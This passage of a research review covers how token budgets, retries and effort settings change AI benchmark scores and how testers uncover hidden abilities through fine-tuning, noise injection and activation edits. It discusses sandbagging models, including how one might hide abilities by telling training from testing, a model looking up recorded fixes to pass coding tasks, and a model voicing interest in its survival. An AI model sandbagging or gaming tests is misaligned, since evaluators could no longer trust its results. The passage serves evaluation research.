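| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
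| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench comes from a token budget only 37% larger than the baseline. Published evaluations stop at between about 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, and the study uses the top of that range as its baseline. All six models were still improving when they reached the larger budget. AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, uses a baseline of 1 million tokens instead and reports that a budget of 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

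The FrontierMath result is less certain than it appears in the table. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems. The gain also varied greatly between models. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### Retries, with and without feedback

Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks. The next table shows how much the success rate rose from the first answer to the best one in the run. For HealthBench, an answer counted as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38.

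| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with feedback, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. Models had no tools on HLE, so without feedback they could hardly find out that an answer was wrong. An agent on TerminalBench can already learn a lot by running commands, though feedback still seemed to help models there improve in fewer submissions. They achieved 90% of their total gain within five submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

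Retries raised HealthBench scores by 14 points, averaged over both conditions, but a larger budget added almost nothing. Most of the gain from retries came within three submissions, which probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Whether feedback is the best use of tokens can also depend on how many there are. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks, comparing independent attempts, longer reasoning without feedback, and an agent that revised its work after feedback, all with the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens per task, independent attempts did best, solving 80%, while the agent solved 58%. With 5,000, the agent solved 93%, independent attempts 78% and longer reasoning 73%. Revising takes tokens, so it works best only when there are enough for a few rounds.

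Even with feedback, later retries help less. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a software agent to learn from its failed attempts. The agent solved 41.7% of tasks at the first attempt, 52.8% within two and 70.7% within 11. Its second attempt solved 19% of the tasks that the first had failed. If every later attempt had solved the same share of the remaining tasks, the total after 11 would have been 93%. Some of the strongest models need retries less on certain tasks. In *DecompGym* (2026), where agents design algorithms and have up to ten attempts, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never needed a second one.

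### One long attempt or ten short ones?

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run (serial use) or split them equally among ten independent runs (parallel use). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at each benchmark's largest budget, counting a task as solved in parallel use if any of the ten short runs solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
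|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Short runs do well on questions that need little work. But if a mathematics problem takes at least 3 million tokens, runs of 1 million tokens will all fail, however many are tried. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens needed for a given task varies fairly little, on a logarithmic scale, between successful runs. Each task therefore behaves roughly as though it had a minimum token budget.

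The average success rate across a benchmark tends to rise by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles, although success on any one task rises sharply over a narrow range of budgets. The average rises smoothly because tasks have different minimum budgets, much as the power law for independent attempts comes from differences in difficulty.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

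The gain on HLE looks sound. In a check against two stronger judges, the model that graded the answers had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect ones. The gain on HealthBench is more doubtful, because a single pass among ten answers is enough and the judge sometimes scores an answer too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the judge's errors can't explain the gain, since scores are too high about as often as they are too low, but such errors cancel only in an average. Suppose an answer deserves 0.28, the pass mark is 0.38, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.24, as measured in the study. One such answer will pass about 34% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of ten will pass 98% of the time. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, which reduces this effect, but judge error probably still accounts for part of the 28-point gain.

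### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can improve on an older one by solving new tasks, using fewer tokens, or succeeding more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves such a task. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest for a task of average difficulty.

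| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Tokens per solution | Reliability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | no clear change | +60.5 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | 33% fewer | +14.6 |
| HLE | +18.8 | no clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | 49% fewer | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | 19% fewer | +10.2 |

Newer models solve more tasks on every benchmark, and on FrontierMath and TerminalBench the improvement is largest on the hardest tasks. The efficiency results were similar on the subset of tasks that every model could solve. Checking this subset matters because newer models also solve harder tasks that take more tokens, which could make the overall efficiency figures misleading. FrontierMath had too few tasks that every model could solve for this check.

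A low budget can hide this kind of progress. Suppose an old model solves 40 tasks, each with less than 1 million tokens, and a new model solves the same 40 plus another 20 that take between 1 million and 10 million. The two models tie when the budget is 1 million tokens per task, but at 10 million the new model solves 60 tasks and the old one still solves 40. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models soon stopped gaining from larger budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving.

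Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but a model's age made little difference on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that scores and the largest useful token budget have both risen over time, with no consistent trend in the gain per token. AISI reports that newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

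### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared how many tokens agents need for a task with how long a skilled person needs. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, it found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The token count rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

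AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so these numbers fit the power law only if "thousands" means hundreds of thousands.

If longer tasks take more tokens, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When a model fails a task that would take a person 20 hours, it may be unable to do the task, or the test may have ended too soon. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that spending may rise because models are completing larger tasks or because tasks of the same size are costing more. A high cost on a large task therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used an unusual amount of compute for a task of that size.

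Some testers have begun to allow longer attempts. Many software benchmarks stop at about $1 to $10 per task, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the AI research organisation Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's own benchmark, MirrorCode, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. A single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and Epoch AI says models have still not fully solved the benchmark.

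Few testers can afford this for every model, so a cheaper forecast would be valuable. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation needed five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its total token limit was more than 1,300 times as high. But ranking two models is easier than predicting their scores, and the short runs could not reliably show which new tasks a new model would solve.

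### Who picks the right answer?

The AISI study gives a run credit if any of its answers is correct, even in the condition without feedback. Users don't have an answer key to pick out the correct answer, so McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use. Scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept correct answers once they found them.

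*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, shows that the gain from repeated runs can depend on having the reference answer. Using that answer to choose the best of three runs by GPT-5.6 Terra raised the average score by 4.5 points. Combining the three runs without it changed the score by −0.2 points using consensus and +0.5 using a majority vote. The reference answer may matter less on other tasks. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

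The same objection applies to oracle feedback, since nobody can tell a model that its answer is wrong when the correct answer is unknown. The 25-point gain on HLE is therefore a good estimate of what a reliable checker would add, but not of what most people with such questions would gain.

A flat curve can also result from how the test is set up. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of runs without feedback ended because the model repeated itself, and only 8% used all 30 million tokens. A higher token limit could not have helped the 92% unless the rule that stops repetitive runs, the instructions or the scaffold (the software around the model) had also changed. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound. A better scaffold might make some of the repetitive runs productive.

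If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, no single score describes the model well. METR suggests reporting the slope, or the cost of reaching a fixed score. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring people becomes more cost-effective than running the agent.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

A larger budget lets a model work for longer, but this can make its answers less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote easy questions with distracting details. In one type, the model has to say how many fruits you have when you have an apple and an orange, but the question also includes irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of these correctly without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long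 to reason, its accuracy on questions with five distractors was about 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

The Claude result is stronger evidence that reasoning caused the errors, because accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. DeepSeek's sharp drop did not appear in that version of the test, so its long answers may have resulted from difficulty with the questions rather than caused the errors. The researchers designed these questions to expose the problem and found no comparable loss on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer, so longer reasoning may affect tendencies as well as accuracy.

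*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) looked for the same effect on ordinary benchmarks. It interrupted six open models at many points in their reasoning and sampled 16 answers at each point. The models' final accuracy was 6 to 13 points below its peak. Some of this drop is probably sampling noise, since the highest of many estimates based on 16 answers each tends to be too high. But on average, 64% of the reasoning came after the peak, so much of it was at least unnecessary.

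Many recent models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Results from late 2026 vary by model and task. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests spatial skills, *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives agents 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks, and *LOLPlay* (2026) has agents play the video game League of Legends in real time.

| Model | Test | Lower effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|---|
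| Claude Opus 5 | *Mine Odyssey* | 35.0% (low) | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | *Bench the Weights* | 12% (low) | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | *Bench the Weights* | 49% (low) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | *Bench the Weights* | 37% (medium) | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *LOLPlay* | 25.0% (low) | 16.7% |

Both clear losses occurred in timed tests, where longer reasoning leaves less time to act. GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond at high effort as at low. Its loss was three tasks out of 36, so chance could also explain it. Gemini 4 Neon had a lower average score at the highest setting but completely solved slightly more problems, 24 compared with 22 in 84 trials. Extra effort raised Claude Opus 5's score by 15.6 points but used 3.4 times as many output tokens.

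Comparing different models by how much they reason is a misleading way to judge whether longer reasoning helps. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that those that reasoned most tended to do worst, with a correlation of −0.75 between the logarithm of reasoning tokens and success. This correlation doesn't mean the weak models would improve by reasoning less. They reasoned almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones, while stronger models reasoned at length only on the hard ones.

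Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, also found that scores can rise with effort partly because the model searches more thoroughly for an existing answer. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro can leave the correct fix in the software's recorded history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at very high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

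They also found that a model can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to very high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. Each task ran only once at each level. In a follow-up on another benchmark, with four runs per task, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The eight failures are therefore weak evidence that the extra effort hurt performance.

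Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt failed an outside check worked better than always using the highest effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The comparison favours the retry method, which gets two attempts at difficult tasks instead of one. The method also needs a reliable check. When Sun and colleagues instead asked models to choose their own effort level from the task description, the models did no better overall than random choice.

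## Does training reveal capabilities that prompting misses?

Longer attempts and retries leave a model's weights unchanged, but a tester with access to the weights can also train the model on the task and see whether its score rises. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common ways to bring out a dangerous capability. One is to prompt a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, usually inside a scaffold. The other is to fine-tune the model for the particular task.

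It is hard to know whether either method has worked. If a model scores 40% after a month of prompting, its true ability could be 40% or 80%. The doubt is greatest when the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden ability of known size, try to bring it out without using what they know, and measure how much they recover.

### Models that need a password

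Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the usual way of building such models. They say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

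The method has four steps:

1. Collect answers to the same kind of problem from a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. Fine-tune a strong model to give the strong answers when the prompt contains a password and the weak answers when it doesn't.
3. Measure the model's accuracy with the password (the ceiling) and without it (the floor).
4. Try to raise its accuracy without using the password.

If the floor is 20%, the ceiling is 70% and an elicitation method reaches 60%, the method has recovered 80% of the gap.

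Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. They then fine-tuned them on correct answers, mostly from GPT-4. On tasks that required long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others. A model locked on both programming and mathematics improved at both after training on only one, even when the two had different passwords.

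Multiple-choice questions were harder to unlock and took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. (The letter of a four-option answer carries at most two bits of information.)

On code critique, the model's accuracy never reached the ceiling, however many demonstrations it received. The critiques it was hiding the ability to write were probably better than the reference critiques used as demonstrations, because the researchers had developed that ability through further training on preferences. When they used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations instead, accuracy came very close to the ceiling.

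Poor demonstrations were a more general problem. Locked models trained on the weaker Llama 7B's answers, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password. Testers will face this problem whenever a model is better at a task than anyone who can demonstrate it. Greenblatt and colleagues say it weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

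A tester who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, and can train the model on the best answers it produces. In one experiment, the locked model answered 640 problems, researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reinforce.

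### Which method recovers the most?

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs, in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering failed on both tasks, and *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

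In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) ran a new comparison that included ordinary models told to underperform and two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. One kind had only a password lock. The other was also "circuit-broken", meaning that extra training had altered its internal activity when the password was missing.

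Five-shot prompting puts five correctly answered questions before the real one. With a prefilled answer, the tester starts the reply with a phrase that commits the model to stating the correct answer, and the model continues from there. Noise injection adds small random changes to all the model's weights. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Mistral-24B, told to underperform | Qwen3-32B, told to underperform | Mistral base model, password-locked | Mistral base model, circuit-broken |
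|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt | 15.6 | 73.0 | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Prefilled answer | 30.8 | 67.8 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| Noise injection | 33.0 | 56.5 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.1 | 63.6 | 28.2 | 58.4 |

Without elicitation, the two models told to underperform scored 24.3% and 27.3%. No method was best for all four models. Fine-tuning did far better than the other methods on Mistral-24B but recovered much less performance than either kind of prompt on the password-locked model, which seems to contradict the earlier studies.

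A shortage of data may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points over five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked model. A tester who fine-tuned the model once, on a handful of examples, could easily conclude that it had few hidden capabilities.

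Some scores were suspicious even before elicitation. When told to underperform, Llama-3.3-70B answered only 6.5% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model can't do that much worse than chance without some ability to identify the right answers and avoid them.

### One correct demonstration

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers who did not know. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two, and could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model it knew to be honest.

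At first the second team couldn't train the models, so it relied mainly on prompts and reading transcripts. It tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant to the task, such as Bible verses. Many prompts, including some of the irrelevant ones, helped the honest models as much as the sandbagging ones. One sandbagging model, Cedar, gained less from prompting than some of the honest models. The team classified only one of the five models correctly and reported that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

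In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models. For each test, it took a transcript of Claude solving one problem that the model found difficult, trained the model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest on the test. Cedar's scores rose above its scores with the password. The other sandbagging model, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges, and the team ran out of time to train it on them. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on these challenges after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Every sandbagging model therefore reached full performance after training on a single demonstration.

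Some honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The team classified only two of the five models correctly even with training, though with more time it would probably have caught Oak and cleared another model.

Keeping the best version probably exaggerated some of the gains. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right, training has no effect on it, and a tester scores ten trained versions on 100 questions each. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average. Using the same questions for every version would reduce this bias because the errors would be correlated, and retesting the chosen version on new questions would remove it.

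An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the model was hiding a capability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models on the task being tested. To find out what a model can do, a tester doesn't need to know why it scored low before training.

Whether a demonstration works can depend on the task it comes from. Cedar underperformed broadly, and a single science demonstration also raised its score by 17 points on cybersecurity and 41 points on noughts and crosses. But training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its cybersecurity score. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals almost disappeared, but the hidden abilities did not return and most scores fell. Prompting can therefore miss a hidden ability even when the model never refuses.

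Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Demonstrations written by another model can also disrupt the reasoning style a model has developed. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but someone still has to judge the results. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* studied what happens when the judge is weaker than the model. In mathematics, science and competitive programming, fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning reliably brought out the abilities of models trained to sandbag.

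### Random noise and targeted edits

Noise injection needs no demonstrations. Random damage may disrupt a model's tendency to underperform before it disrupts its underlying ability, so a sandbagging model may improve while a model that isn't sandbagging gets worse. The method works best when a prompt has told the model to underperform. In those cases, Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise was typically about twice the original.

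For Cedar and Oak, the best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the original on tasks where they underperformed and 1.04 times on tasks where they did not. Taking the best of many noisy scores tends to push the ratio above 1 even if noise doesn't improve performance, so a tester would have had trouble telling which tasks the models underperformed on. Le and colleagues found that noise failed on all eleven password-locked models they tested. A failure to improve under noise is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden capabilities.

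Le and colleagues got much better results by changing the model's internal activity in a targeted way. They recorded this activity when a model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, at each layer of the network. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at a layer, then h·v measures how far along the direction it lies. The method, called reference-grafting, replaces that amount with t*, its average value during honest answers:

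h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

In one small Qwen model, h·v was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose sharply around +31, 61% of the way to +68. Setting the value to zero left it below this threshold and recovered only 26% of the gap. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount instead of setting a value, so it can also stop short of the threshold. Le and colleagues believe this is why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*.

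Grafting at a few selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on the eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. It restored hidden programming ability in three coding models but was unreliable in a general-purpose one. It failed on the circuit-broken model, where later layers undid the change.

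The method's main weakness is that it needs examples of the model's internal activity during honest answers. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues obtained these examples by supplying the password. Niyigaba and colleagues point out that a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation, so they use the activity produced by a prefilled answer instead. They look for the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) whose coordination with related heads weakens most when the model underperforms.

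When Mistral-24B had been told to underperform, switching off those heads raised its score on general-knowledge questions from 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of random heads gave a score of 22%. Across the four models in the study, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when a model was answering honestly. Training small adjustments to the selected heads, with as many demonstrations as for fine-tuning, raised Mistral-24B's score to 71%. The password-locked base model reached 52% with this method, compared with 28% for full fine-tuning.

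### Did training uncover the ability or teach it?

A higher score after training doesn't by itself show whether the model already had the ability or acquired it during training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that the model could already reach more reliable, and creation as making new behaviour reachable. The boundary between them depends on how rare an output can be and still count as reachable.

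With password-locked models, researchers can tell whether training revealed a capability or taught it, because entering the password shows how well the model could already perform. For a model whose earlier ability is unknown, the most obvious clue is the number of training examples. One solved problem isn't enough to teach organic chemistry, so if training on a single example takes a model from poor to good performance in the subject, the model must already have had most of the ability.

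Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is measured in bits and is high when the correct answer is surprising. After training, the tester measures the average loss on new questions, L. For n examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the excess description length is

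EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L

EDL estimates how much information the model took from the examples that also helps with new questions. Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after one example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples and averages 1.1 bits, which is 0.9 above its final loss, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn far more from the examples.

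*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. Bringing out existing knowledge took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well. Controlled experiments showed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Another check is to limit how much of the model training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 400 bytes, so most of the knowledge behind a large gain must have come from the rest of the model.

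Success after a small amount of training doesn't prove that a model already had the capability, because some tasks can be taught with one example. In the noughts and crosses test that Taylor and colleagues used, the opponent always made the same replies. After training on one winning game, most models won almost every time, because they could repeat the moves without necessarily having learned how to play.

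A single example can also teach the answer format. If a test accepts only the letter B and the model keeps writing "The answer is Paris", one example may raise the model's score from zero to a level that reflects its ability. This does uncover an ability, but one the model was already showing in a format the test rejected. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that learning the format isn't confused with learning the task.

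Training provides stronger evidence that a model already had a capability when the examples don't contain the missing knowledge. If training a model on history questions sharply raises its biology score, the examples can't have taught it the biology. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on demonstrations from a single subject area, performance in the others usually recovered too. They also trained models on the weak answers the models already gave without the password, which slightly improved accuracy on two of the four tasks.

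The edits to internal activity support the same conclusion. Reference-grafting sets the same value for every question, so it can't indicate which option is correct. Le and colleagues fitted the direction on grade-school science questions and used it to recover withheld knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. Niyigaba and colleagues' result with attention heads is also hard to explain as teaching, since switching off part of a model adds no facts.

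These checks can confirm that a model already had an ability, but a negative result doesn't show that the ability was absent. For example, training Oak on unrelated tasks didn't raise its cybersecurity score, even though it already had the ability.

Giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability helps to show how much the examples themselves can teach. If that model gains 10 points and the suspect model gains 40, the examples alone probably don't explain the other 30. But models differ in how quickly they learn, so subtracting one gain from the other gives only a rough estimate. Llama-3.1-8B was also an imperfect comparison for Taylor and colleagues, because it seems to have had some unused ability of its own, even without any concealment. One programming demonstration raised its score on reasoning problems as much as a reasoning demonstration did.

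A large gain can have several causes at once. Oak gained about 35 points on cybersecurity from training on one demonstration, but the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points may have come from ordinary under-elicitation, something the demonstration taught, or picking the best version. Training can also repair damage. On reasoning problems, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, it scored 8 points below the original Llama model even with its password. Training on one demonstration recovered 7 of those points.

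For safety decisions, the resources needed to bring out an ability may matter more than where it came from. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to unlock an ability that is already present, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. If one example is enough to make a model dangerous, a developer should worry about it, whether the example unlocked the ability or taught it.

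### Models that nobody built to underperform

A password lock is a simple rule, but a model might hide an ability in response to much more complicated features of its situation. Greenblatt and colleagues add that the abilities they hid may be unusually easy to find. They trained most of the models to perform well at the task when given the password, which may have made the skill easier to bring out. The weak answers also came from models trained to copy the strong ones, so they gave reinforcement learning something to build on, which a real model's poor answers might not do.

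Adding the lock after a model has learned the task may also make it easier to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained 18-million-parameter models on a toy task of applying simple functions to four numbers. Models that had the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as those that got it later. The number was still small, but results from such small models on a toy task are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

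Le and colleagues tried a less artificial kind of lock, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested a test and for right answers otherwise. The model's accuracy was 85% without such hints and 4% with them, and grafting recovered about 99% of the gap. But the direction that unlocked this model differed from those for models that had a password or instructions to underperform. A direction found in one kind of sandbagging model may therefore not work on another, including one that began to underperform without being trained to.

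Taylor and colleagues are also cautious about their success with one demonstration. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same Llama model and were trained directly to follow a rule. A model that decides for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the tester's methods. If it can recognise training, it could perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it could avoid good answers so consistently that there would be none to reward.

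Training with a weak supervisor has the same limitation. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that the approach can work as long as the model can't tell training from deployment. The experiments used short, single-step tasks. In a long programming or research project, a model would have many more chances to do poor work deliberately, for example by reading the wrong data file. The supervisor might not be able to tell this from an honest mistake.

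## How does elicitation effort change a risk assessment?

Developers and governments often assess a model's risk by comparing its test scores with a threshold. More elicitation effort usually raises the score, so it can change whether the model crosses the threshold. The effect is easiest to see in hacking tests, where tasks are long and a program can check whether an attack worked.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a security company, on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers usually allow. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

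As on other benchmarks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If a company's threshold were 25%, this model would score below it with 20 million tokens and above it with 30 million.

AISI also tests whole attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude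 Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger token budget.

The range was also easier than a real target. It had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. These missing defences made the model look more dangerous than it was, while the token limit made it look less dangerous, and nobody knows which error was larger.

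AISI has since removed some of this doubt by building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence. It also reports that the model's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" on its own scale of hacking ability, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating.

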